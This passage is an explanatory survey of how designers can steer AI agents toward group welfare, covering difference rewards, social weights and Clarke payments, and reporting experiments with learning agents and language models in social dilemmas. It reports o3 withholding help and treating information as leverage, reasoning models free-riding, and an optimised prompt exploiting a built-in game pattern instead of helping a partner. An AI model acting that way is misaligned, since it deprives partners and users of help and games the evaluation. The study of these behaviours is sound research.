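Bob and Mary have to exchange his glass and her wine at the same time. Whoever handed over an item first would have nothing, which would lower the minimum welfare to 0, so the egalitarian rule blocks either transfer on its own.

Even when agents can pay each other, they may need to trade several items in one deal. In an example from Endriss and colleagues, one agent holds two items that it values at 7 together, but at only 2 and 3 separately. A second agent values them at 8 together and 3 each. Selling the pair raises the total value from 7 to 8. Selling just one item lowers it to 5 or 6, so no price would make that deal acceptable to both agents.

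Endriss and colleagues prove that any deal, however many agents and items it involves, can be the only way to reach the best allocation, unless the deal consists of separate deals between different sets of agents. For any other deal, they choose utilities so that the agents would accept only that deal from the starting allocation. This works even if each agent only divides bundles into good and bad ones.

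If agents can pay each other and a bundle is always worth the sum of its items' separate values, they can reach the highest total by moving one item at a time, since each item only has to go to whoever values it most. Mary's utilities don't meet this condition because the glass and the wine are worth 5 and 7 separately but 17 together. Under the egalitarian rule, however, the agents may need a deal that involves all of them, even if each item is worth either 0 or 1 to each agent.

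Finding the right deal can also be difficult. Endriss and Maudet, in *Multiagent Resource Allocation and Welfare Engineering*, report that finding the allocation with the highest total is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Deciding whether one-item deals can reach that allocation is also NP-hard. *Good Things Come to Those Who Swap Objects on Paths* (2019) reports the same difficulty in deciding whether a particular agent can end up with a particular object when agents can swap only with their neighbours in a network. The agents can still safely stop early, because no deal lowers the group's score.

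Designers can use the method with welfare functions that nobody would choose for people. Endriss and Maudet suggest an "elitist" function, which scores the group by its best-off member, for cases where several agents have the same task and only one needs to finish it. But they find that the method doesn't work for reducing envy. An agent envies another if it would prefer the other's items to its own, so a deal between Bob and Mary could make a third agent envious, and a rule based only on Bob's and Mary's utilities can't account for this.

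The designer must be able to write the acceptance rule into every agent, but doesn't need to know anyone's utilities. The egalitarian rule also requires the agents in a deal to tell each other their utilities on a common scale. If Bob's and Mary's agents belong to rival owners, Mary's owner can prevent the swap by having her agent report that the glass is worth 2, which would make the swap appear to lower the minimum utility from 3 to 2.

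With payments, both owners gain from the swap, but each may bluff to get a better price. If Bob's agent claims the swap is worth only 4 to him and Mary's claims it would cost her 5, they miss a deal worth 7 in total. The theorem about payments assumes that bluffing doesn't prevent deals. According to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), no mechanism for decentralised bargaining with private information can guarantee both Pareto efficiency and honest behaviour.

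Endriss and Maudet suggest that owners could agree to a rule before they know whether they will be in Bob's position or Mary's. Owners who jointly paid for a satellite, for example, might want an egalitarian rule for sharing it. Someone would still have to check that their agents followed the rule.

### Difference rewards

If agents learn from rewards, the designer can choose the rewards instead of writing rules for deals. Wolpert and Tumer require that when one agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward should rise if and only if the group score rises. A weaker requirement, that the rewards add up to the group score, isn't enough. Row's and Column's payoffs add up to the utilitarian score, and both players still defect.

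They achieve this by rewarding each agent for the difference it makes. If *G* is the group score, agent *i*'s reward is:

*D*ᵢ = *G*(what everyone did) − *G*(the same, with agent *i*'s action replaced by a default)

Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. It is more commonly called the difference reward. The second term doesn't depend on what agent *i* did, so when only agent *i* changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group score.

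In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, let *G* be the sum of the payoffs and let the default be to defect. Row's rewards are then:

| Outcome | Group score | Score if Row had defected | Row's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Row alone defects | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Column alone defects | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Row earns 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, whatever Column does, so cooperation is now the dominant choice. If the default action were cooperation, Row would earn 0 by cooperating and −1 by defecting, and the incentive would be the same.

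A simpler solution is to reward every agent with the whole group score. Row would then get 4 instead of 3 by cooperating when Column cooperates, and 3 instead of 2 by cooperating when Column defects, so cooperation is dominant here too. But this reward is harder to learn from, because Row can receive 3 after either choice, depending on what Column did.

The problem is worse in large groups. Suppose each of 100 agents adds 1 to the group score by cooperating, and the other 99 cooperate at random half the time. Their choices typically move the score about 5 points above or below its average, while Row's choice changes it by only 1. Row would need about 200 trials of each action to detect that difference with reasonable confidence. The difference reward cancels out the other agents' contributions, so Row gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting from the first trial. When contributions don't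 simply add up, the difference reward removes only some of the noise.

### A test on traffic

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) applies difference rewards to networks in which adding a link can make everyone worse off. In its example, six drivers travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has one road that delays each driver by 10*x* when *x* drivers use it, and another that delays each by 50 + *x*. With three drivers on each route, every driver's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

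A shortcut with cost 10 + *x* then opens between the routes, letting drivers use both 10*x* roads and neither of the others. The first driver to take it has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. A second driver follows, leaving two drivers on each of the three possible routes and everyone with a cost of 92. Nobody can now lower their own cost by switching back alone.

If each driver's reward fell by whatever they added to the total cost, the first driver wouldn't switch. Switching would raise the total cost from 6 × 83 = 498 to 524, mainly because the cost to each of the three drivers on the other route would rise to 93. The first driver's reward would therefore fall by 26, even though the cost of their own journey would fall by 2.

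Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea in simulated data networks, where an agent at each router decided where to send packets. When agents chose the lowest-cost path for their own packets, the cost per packet was up to 32% higher than when they learned from difference rewards. The learning agents also almost always avoided the paradox, even though their cost estimates were less accurate than the other agents' information. They learned from only a rough approximation of the difference reward, so the method may also work in real systems where the exact value is hard to compute.

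Difference rewards can't solve problems of trust. In the Stag Hunt, the group score is 8 if both agents hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they do different things. With hare as the default, an agent who hunts stag alone gets a reward of 3 − 6 = −3, so hunting hare together is still an equilibrium. Wolpert and Tumer's theorem guarantees only that no agent can improve the group score at an equilibrium by acting alone, so two agents might still improve it by acting together.

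To calculate a difference reward, the designer needs a formula for the group score that also works for actions nobody took. If an action affects later events, the calculation replaces those events with defaults too. The designer then has to know which events the action affects, but doesn't have to predict what would have happened without it.

The designer must also control the agents' goals. Wolpert and Tumer assume that "the entire 'psychology' of the individual agents is at our disposal", so they see no need for mechanisms that encourage honesty. This assumption fails when the agents have rival owners. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row's agent gets a difference reward of 1, but Row's principal gets a payoff of 0. A principal who could change the agent's goal would switch it back to the original payoffs. Principals could also distort the group score by misreporting their utilities.

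### A weight on other agents' payoffs

A designer can also make each agent care somewhat about the others. Suppose an agent maximises its own payoff plus λ times the other agent's payoff. It is selfish if λ is 0 and counts both payoffs equally if λ is 1. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, Row now compares these values:

| | Row cooperates | Row defects | Cooperating is better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Column cooperates** | 2 + 2λ | 3 | λ > ½ |
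| **Column defects** | 3λ | 1 + λ | λ > ½ |

Cooperation is therefore dominant when λ is above ½. The threshold is what a player loses by cooperating, 1, divided by what the other player gains, 2. In the earlier four-player public goods game, a contributor loses 5 and gives 5 to each of the three others, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 15 = ⅓.

The threshold depends on how the designer compares the agents' utilities. Multiplying Row's payoffs by ten leaves Row's preferences unchanged, but cooperating then lowers Row's payoff by 10 and raises Column's by 2, so Row cooperates only if λ is above 5. Column's cooperation lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises Row's by 20, so Column cooperates if λ is above 0.05.

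*Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) applies this idea to language models. Each agent maximises (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times the group's average payoff. Because the average includes the agent's own payoff, λ has a different scale, and the threshold of ½ in the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes ⅔.

They study *n* agents that share a resource with a fixed capacity, such as a limit on calls to an online service. Each agent gains 1 from every unit it uses. When total use exceeds the capacity, every extra unit causes a loss of β, which the agents share equally. If β is between 1 and *n*, an extra unit is bad for the group, which gains 1 − β, but good for the agent that takes it, which gains 1 − β/*n*. An agent has no reason to take more if:

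(1 − λ)(1 − β/*n*) + λ(1 − β)/*n* ≤ 0

Multiplying by *n* and rearranging gives λ ≥ (*n* − β)/(*n* − 1). With five agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is 3.4 ÷ 4 = 0.85. If β rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.5 because the agents bear more of the damage themselves.

With 100 agents and β = 1.6, the threshold is λ = 0.994, at which an agent values another agent's payoff at about 0.62 of its own. At the threshold for five agents, the fraction is 0.53. The 100-agent threshold is so close to 1, which would mean perfect impartiality, mostly because the group's average gives each agent a weight of only 1/*n*. A designer who adds agents therefore has to raise λ to keep the same concern for each of the others.

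Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the prediction with five small language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, and they varied λ from 0 to 1. Five agents shared a capacity of 20 units for 20 rounds. With β = 1.6, overload was common at low values of λ and fell sharply near λ = 0.85, although it fell more gradually in some models. With β = 3, which they tried on one model, overload persisted when λ was below 0.5 and disappeared when it was higher.

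This is weak evidence about how language models behave, because the models only proposed possible demands, and a formula scored the proposals and chose one. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model would act on an instruction to consider the group. The formula also differed from the theory by leaving the agent's own share of the overload cost out of its private score and by rescaling the private and group scores separately. The point at which overload disappears depends partly on that rescaling.

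To use this method, a designer needs to set every agent's λ and estimate how each agent's actions affect the others. Mumcu and Yilmaz warn that noisy or delayed estimates could weaken the effect. They assume all agents are alike, but suggest that agents with more power over shared resources, such as those with permission to change a database, might need larger weights.

Rival owners have a reason to set λ to 0. If Row's agent has a λ of 0.6 and Column's has a λ of 0, Row cooperates and Column defects, so Row's owner gets 0 and Column's gets 3. Like the two firms that understated their costs, the owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma over which λ to give their agents. They would need something like a binding contract to make a higher λ worth choosing.

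### Getting agents to report truthfully

When owners control their agents, the designer can still ask the agents for their preferences and use the answers to choose an outcome, but the agents may lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no voting rule fully solves this problem. Suppose a rule picks one winner from the agents' reported rankings, agents can have any ranking, and at least three outcomes can win. Then either one agent is a dictator, whose favourite among those outcomes always wins, or some agent can sometimes get a better result by misreporting. The theorem is closely related to Arrow's, which concerns the consistency of the group's ordering rather than honesty.

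The earlier example with 23 voters shows how misreporting can work. Under the Borda count, C beat B by 25 points to 24. Nine voters ranked the options B, C, A. If two of them report B, A, C instead, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins. If all nine do this, A wins, which is the worst result for them. Strategic voters therefore have to guess what the others will do, and they can end up with a worse result than if they had reported honestly.

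Restricting the possible preferences can remove the incentive to misreport them. For example, if the researchers vote on the size of an emergency reserve and have single-peaked preferences, the group can choose the median of their reported favourites. If Nadia's favourite is above the median, reporting a higher number doesn't change the result, and reporting one below the median can only move the result further from her favourite.

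Payments offer another solution. Suppose three agents choose between X and Y. Agent 1 values X at 5, agent 2 values Y at 3, and agent 3 values Y at 1. Each values the other option at 0. X has the higher total, 5 against 4, so the rule picks X. Under a scheme that the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, each agent then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total under X | Payment |
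|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (from Y) | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 (from X) | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 (from X) | 5 | 0 |

Agent 1's report affects whether X wins, but the price of 4 depends only on the other agents' reports. If X were worth only 3.5 to agent 1, agent 1 could make X win by exaggerating, but it would pay 4 and lose 0.5. Agent 2 could make Y win by reporting a value above 4, but it would pay 4 for an outcome it values at 3. Reporting honestly is a dominant strategy for each agent.

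Agent 1's net gain is 5 − 4 = 1, which is the group's total with agent 1 minus the total without it. A Clarke payment therefore gives a selfish agent a difference reward in money. The agent can keep its own goal because the payment charges it for the loss it causes the others.

When agents bid for a single item, the winner's Clarke payment is the second-highest bid. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes but does not run an experiment to test whether language models bid honestly under this rule. In the design, three agents value an item at 40, 65 and 90, so the third should win and pay 65 if all three bid honestly.

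### The cost of Clarke payments

Agent 1's payment of 4 has to leave the group. If agents 2 and 3 shared it, each would get 2 and would want to raise the payment. Agent 3 could report that Y was worth 1.9, which would raise the payment to 4.9 and its own refund to 2.45. If each agent's refund depended only on the other agents' reports, no agent would gain by lying, but such refunds can't always return all the money. In general, no scheme can always choose the outcome with the highest total, make honesty a dominant strategy and keep all the money in the group.

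The loss can be larger than the benefit. After the payment, the three agents keep only 1 of the 5 units that X creates, whereas a simple majority vote would have chosen Y and given them 4. If the researchers made Clarke payments in tokens, they might have to leave them unused. If the payment goes to someone whose welfare counts, such as the company that runs the system, it is a transfer, not a loss.

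The designer needs to control only the outcome and the payments, and doesn't have to know the agents' values in advance. But the agents must be able to pay, and the total measures welfare only if money is worth the same to each of them. Otherwise, a rich owner seeking a small benefit can outbid a poor owner with a greater need. The scheme also maximizes a total, possibly weighted, so it doesn't suit a group that has chosen the egalitarian function.

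Clarke payments work with rival owners as long as each agent acts alone. Suppose agents 2 and 3 agree to each report that Y is worth 6, so Y wins by 12 to 5. Neither pays anything, because Y would still have won by 6 to 5 if either one had been absent. They get an outcome worth a combined 4 to them, and agent 1 loses the 5 it would have had from X.

A single owner can do the same by sending two agents that appear to be independent. Chevaleyre and colleagues call this the problem of false-name bids, and note that preventing users from owning several agents is technically very difficult or impossible.

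## Experiments with learning agents and language models in standard games

These methods all assume that an agent acts on its goal. The clearest tests of how AI systems behave use games with known payoffs, because researchers can work out the best outcome for the group and check whether the agents reach it.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring it reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained such agents on two simple video games. In one of them, Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and a rival hit twice leaves the game for a while. Firing earns no reward, but the shooter has all the apples while the rival is away. Agents learned to fire more often when apples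 were scarcer or rivals stayed out longer.

No single action in Gathering counts as cooperating or defecting, so Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful and aggressive agents against each other and put their average rewards in a two-by-two table. If the table forms a social dilemma, they call the game a sequential social dilemma. They distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Players have only the greed motive in Chicken, only the fear motive in the Stag Hunt, and both in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

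The second game, Wolfpack, rewards two wolves for being close together when one catches the prey. Both games produced Prisoner's Dilemma payoff tables, yet the same change to the training conditions could encourage cooperation in one and discourage it in the other, so the payoff table alone was not enough to predict what the agents would learn.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures how strong the conflict is in games like these. Each agent keeps a share *s* of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest *s* at which every agent still prefers to cooperate. For Row and Column it is ⅔, because a lone defector keeps 3*s* and receives nothing from the player it exploits, while mutual cooperation gives each player 2. This matches the earlier threshold of λ = ½, since an agent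 that keeps ⅔ of its own reward and receives ⅓ of the other's gives half as much weight to the other's reward as to its own.

In the Commons Harvest game, seven agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties, and a bare patch never recovers. Groups of two to four agents did well, but larger groups stripped the patches. When the seven agents each kept 33% of their rewards and shared the rest, they picked an average total of 295 apples. When they kept 29%, they picked 540. At that level, an agent values another's apple at about 0.4 of its own. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, the corresponding threshold was between 25% and 29%. In one recorded run, an agent became a full-time cleaner and got its rewards from its share of the others' apples.

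A third game, about mushrooms, wasn't a social dilemma, although it looked like one. Eating the mushrooms that benefit everyone makes more of them grow, so even a selfish agent gains by it in the long run. Agents trained in the full group from the start didn't learn this, as the reward came much later, and so they did poorly. Sharing rewards didn't help.

These thresholds assume that the group wants the highest total. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness instead, which adds up the logarithms of the payoffs and so ranks outcomes as the Nash product does with a baseline of 0. If each agent gives the logarithm of the other's payoff a weight of α, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when:

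α ≥ (log T − log R) ÷ (log R − log S)

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the threshold is about 0.26, compared with ½ if the agents add up the payoffs themselves. But defecting remains the best reply to a defector until α reaches 1, so when α is between about 0.26 and 1, the agents are in a kind of Stag Hunt. The threshold also depends on the zero point. Adding 10 to every payoff raises it to 0.44.

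### Fifteen language models in 1,535 scenarios

Language models can play a game from a written description, without any practice. The largest test of this kind is GT-HarmBench, by Cobben and colleagues. They started with 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 classified 604 entries as involving strategic choices by several parties, and matched each with the games that could represent it, about three per risk. It then wrote a story for each of the 1,816 risk-game pairs, with a version for each player and no game-theory terms. In one story, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals. Each can explain every risk to patients or hurry them into signing, and if only one hurries them, that one will impress the sponsor.

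GPT-5.1, which wrote the stories, also graded them for realism and fit with the intended game, and 1,535 passed. These consist of 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, 379 games of Chicken, 317 Stag Hunts, 180 coordination games (in which the players only need to match), 141 Battles of the Sexes and 28 games with no conflict. A program confirmed that the payoffs had the right structure in all but five. In a small human check, two members of the research team read 30 of the stories without seeing the payoffs and agreed about the game in 26.

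The models advised each player separately, without information about who was advising the other. In the main results, the same model advised both, and a scenario counted as a success only if the two answers together gave the highest total payoff. This standard is demanding because a model that recommended cooperation in a random 70% of its answers would produce mutual cooperation only 49% of the time.

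The 15 models succeeded in 61% of scenarios on average. They range from GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, released in 2024, to GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, released in December 2025. Here are the success rates for seven of them:

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | All six games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 92% | 68% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 44% | 84% | 81% |
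| GPT-4o | 79% | 88% | 45% | 72% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 40% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 57% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 50% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 47% | 57% | 61% |

Models with the same overall score failed in different games. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 63%, but Gemini usually cooperated in Chicken, where the only reason to defect is greed, and in the Stag Hunt, where the only reason is fear. It rarely cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both reasons apply. GPT-5.2 did better in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, which is odd because, of the two, only the Stag Hunt gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate. The wording may explain this, since GPT-5.1's template for the Stag Hunt called cooperation the "risky" option, which a cautious model might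 avoid. In Battle of the Sexes, the average score was 47%, no better than tossing coins.

When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five more times on 278 scenarios, the scores typically changed by less than two percentage points. They couldn't repeat the 2% result for Grok 4.1 Fast because its provider had withdrawn the model.

Pairing each model's answers with those of other models lowered the success rate by 6 points on average and by 13 points in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate fell by 44 points in that game because its partners often defected. Deployed agents will often meet agents built on other models, so the main results probably overstate how often they would succeed.

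The three welfare functions agree in 90% of the scenarios, so the benchmark provides little evidence for choosing between them. The exact payoffs that GPT-5.1 made up matter little outside Chicken. In all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff by a clear margin. In Chicken, randomly redrawing the payoffs while keeping their order changed the best outcome in 67% of draws, but the ranking of the models stayed almost the same.

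### Changing the description

Cooperation in these results depends heavily on the stories. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories, the success rate fell by 10.6 percentage points. When they removed the stories and showed only a payoff table with labels such as "Action A", cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma almost disappeared. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate fell from 98% to 0%. Of the 14 models tested this way, only GPT-4o (29%) and Llama 3.3 70B (8%) reached mutual cooperation more than occasionally.

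Describing the games only by their payoffs improved some results. Success in the coordination game rose by 18 points on average, and Claude 4.5 Opus improved by 20 points in the Stag Hunt. The models appear to act more like the self-interested players of game theory when a game is described in that theory's terms, which improves results when the players' interests coincide but worsens them when those interests conflict.

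The order of the options also affected the results. In the coordination game with payoffs shown, models often matched by choosing whichever option came first. Shuffling the order separately for each player lowered their performance by 10.5 points.

Cobben and colleagues also tested five interventions on six models by adding a few sentences to each story. The interventions were a message from the other player, a contract binding the other player, a penalty for breaking an agreement, an offer of payment and a mediator's recommendation. All five raised the average success rate from its baseline of 62%, the mediator's recommendation by 31 points and the contract by only 3. The benefit also varied by model, from 4 points for GPT-5 Mini to 31 for DeepSeek V3.2.

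The contract's weak effect makes sense, because defecting against a player who is bound to cooperate still gives a higher payoff in both Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, each player read that the other had made a commitment, so both often went straight. This raised crashes from 6% to 38%, while messages raised them to 26%.

The mediator's success is harder to interpret. In the added text, a respected expert privately recommended the cooperative action. This left the payoffs unchanged and gave no information about what the other player would do, so defecting still gave a higher payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The result shows that models tend to follow expert advice in a prompt, but not that a working mediator would change the behaviour of agents whose owners want them to win.

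### Reasoning models and free-riding

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with ordinary language models in a repeated public goods game. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every copy first chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. It could then contribute up to 20 tokens to a pot that was multiplied by 1.6. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

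Full contribution would have earned each agent 52 tokens per round, and universal free-riding 40. The results below come from runs between January and March 2025, and a free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
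| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The first three are ordinary models and the rest are reasoning models. Some of o1-mini's explanations gave the textbook argument that contributing nothing maximises its own payoff when nobody can impose sanctions. Llama's explanations more often mentioned the project's total earnings. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) found a similar difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. In groups of four that mixed the two models, o1 reduced the group's gains.

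It is less clear that reasoning itself is the cause. All the reasoning models in the table came from one company, which also trained them differently from the others in many other ways. More reasoning effort raised o3-mini's average contribution. Its payoff fell because the agents spent more on punishments, each of which cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The high-effort result comes from a single run, however. Later results also count against a general rule. Claude 4.5 Opus reasoned before answering in GT-HarmBench and had the best score, and Cobben and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a model's capability and the welfare it achieved.

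Some models also withhold help even when they would lose nothing by giving it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 often did this and treated information as leverage in its reasoning, even though the task involved no market or bargaining. GPT-4.1-mini rarely withheld help on purpose but did badly because it wasn't competent enough at the task. A group score alone wouldn't show which of these failures had occurred.

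### Paying to help another agent

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested newer models on a common problem in shared work, where one agent must pay for a check that mainly benefits another. Two agents each choose an option, and each has one option with a hidden danger that only the other agent can discover. An agent can either answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35 or pay to look up the other's danger and post a warning. A correct final choice earns an agent 0.15, and both get another 0.50 if both choose correctly.

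The cost of looking determines which game the agents are in. An agent without a warning normally picks the dangerous option because it looks the most valuable, so one agent's payoffs are:

| Cost of looking | Both help | Only the other helps | Neither helps | Helps alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.10 | Stag Hunt |
| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.20 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
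| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.40 | No dilemma, as helping isn't worth the cost |

When helping cost 0.10, GPT-5.6 Sol always helped and its pairs always succeeded. Claude Opus 4.8 pairs succeeded 78% of the time, Muse Spark 1.1 pairs 22%, and Claude Fable 5 pairs never. As the cost rose, Sol's rate of helping fell from 99% at 0.15 to 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. A selfish agent would stop helping at 0.15, but Sol mostly continued until the cost was near 0.30, where helping stops being good for the pair. Each setting had 45 episodes. More than half of Fable 5's outputs at the cost of 0.10 were in the wrong format, so formatting errors may partly explain its failure.

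Malenfant then isolated the decision to help. The other agent followed a script, so the team was certain to succeed if the helper looked up that agent's danger. The experiment varied the helper's share of the team reward. With a cost of 0.10, helping adds 0.55 to the total payoff, but the helper gains only if its share is above 45%. Sol followed its private payoff almost exactly. It never helped when helping would lower its payoff by 0.05, and always did when helping would raise it by 0.05. When helping would lower their own payoffs, Fable 5 helped in 98% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 46%. All three answered every question about the payoffs correctly, so the differences weren't due to misunderstanding.

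Of the three models, Sol was the most helpful in the full game and the least helpful in the isolated decision, while Fable 5 was the reverse. A single cooperation score for each model would not show this difference.

### Why the studies disagree

Models tend to defect when experimenters show them only the payoffs for a single round. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models mostly defect in such games without a mechanism to encourage cooperation, which fits the GT-HarmBench results with the stories removed. A story about patients or weapons gives a model reasons to cooperate that a payoff table leaves out.

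Repeated play also changes the incentives. When *The Memory Curse* (2026) told agents that another round was 99% likely and that they should aim for long-term reward, some models cooperated almost fully. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt leaned towards cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither result shows that the models cared about the group, because the threat of retaliation gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate.

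In repeated games, language models differ in how they respond to defection. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments in which Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave defection more readily than people do, while GPT-4 never cooperated again after the other player defected once. In *The Memory Curse*, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated less when it could see more of the game's history. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o often defected in the first round of two repeated games.

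Instructions are another source of disagreement. Some studies tell the model to maximise its reward, while others give it no goal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity between the players can induce cooperation. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the agent's persona, instructions and memory format in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with fixed payoffs. It counts an answer as defection if the program can't read it after one retry, so a model that ignores the required format will look selfish.

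### What these games cannot show

The payoffs stated in a game may not match a model's own preferences, just as they may not match a human player's. When Claude 4.5 Opus advises a psychiatrist not to hurry patients, it may be choosing what is best for the two psychiatrists, or it may be protecting the patients, whom the welfare score leaves out. Both motives lead to the same advice here, but they would lead to different behaviour if cooperation between the players harmed everyone else, as it does when two firms keep prices high.

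Cooperating can also conflict with serving a principal. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an adviser that recommends cooperation gets its principal a lower payoff than if it had recommended defection, whatever the other player does. GT-HarmBench counts the recommendation as a success if the other adviser also recommends cooperation, but a principal whose rival defected might call it a failure of control. The models in these games rarely have a principal who can object, replace them or rewrite their instructions.

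Agents can reach a good group outcome without cooperating. When Malenfant used an automatic method to improve the models' prompts, the success rate of Muse Spark 1.1 rose from 22% to 100%, but the rate at which it looked up dangers for its partner fell from 51% to almost zero. The new prompts relied on a pattern that Malenfant had deliberately built into the game, in which the option with the highest value was always the dangerous one. Removing the pattern cut the success rate to 12.5%, and reversing it cut the rate to zero.

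Most of these games are also symmetric, so nobody has to decide whose needs matter more. But Nadia's and Omar's agents could both be willing to cooperate and still disagree about whose jobs should run tonight.

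## Experiments with agents that serve different users and share a resource

Paliskara and colleagues ran Nadia's and Omar's night about 20 times for each model and arrangement, as one of 77 scenarios in four environments that resemble office work. They compared a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user, with teams in which each user has their own agent. The agents in a peer-to-peer team can message each other, while those in a silent team can't. The table gives average scores for coordinators and peer-to-peer teams with two of the five models tested, as a percentage of the best possible result:

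| Environment | What counts as success | Claude Opus 5 coordinator | Claude Opus 5 team | Claude Sonnet 5 coordinator | Claude Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of the jobs finished overnight | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Merge queue | Value of the software fixes merged before a release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
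| Personal assistants | One user's special request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

Conflicting preferences are one possible reason the teams did worse. But a coordinator differs from a team in other ways, and many of the failures don't look like agents competing on behalf of their users.

### The overnight token budget

Nadia's 40 jobs are evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants all ten of his runs for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar's 40 jobs are routine, and Rosa says her two-stage build can wait until Friday. Each agent starts with only its own user's request. Paliskara and colleagues gave every job a value based on these descriptions and scored each night by the total value of the finished jobs. The agents never see these values. The score is therefore a utilitarian welfare function whose weights the experimenters chose. One sensible plan would run all of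 Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million of the 100 million tokens.

All the jobs start automatically. Each needs about 900 minutes, and together they need almost three times the budget, so an agent has to stop some of them. If no agent intervenes, the budget runs out when the jobs are about a third done, and almost nothing finishes. Across the 25 token-budget scenarios, silent teams reached 7% of the optimum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

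Messages helped, but in large teams most agents never acted. With Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents in teams of four acted during the night, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. An agent that waits for others to cut their jobs behaves like a free rider in the public goods game. But doing nothing often hurts the agent's own user too. For example, Nadia's agent could give some of her jobs extra workers so that they finish before the tokens run out. In a delegation game, failing to do this would count against the agent's individual capability, even before considering cooperation.

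Paliskara and colleagues linked larger teams' lower scores to low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens spent on jobs that never finished. This link is a correlation, and teams of different sizes faced different scenarios.

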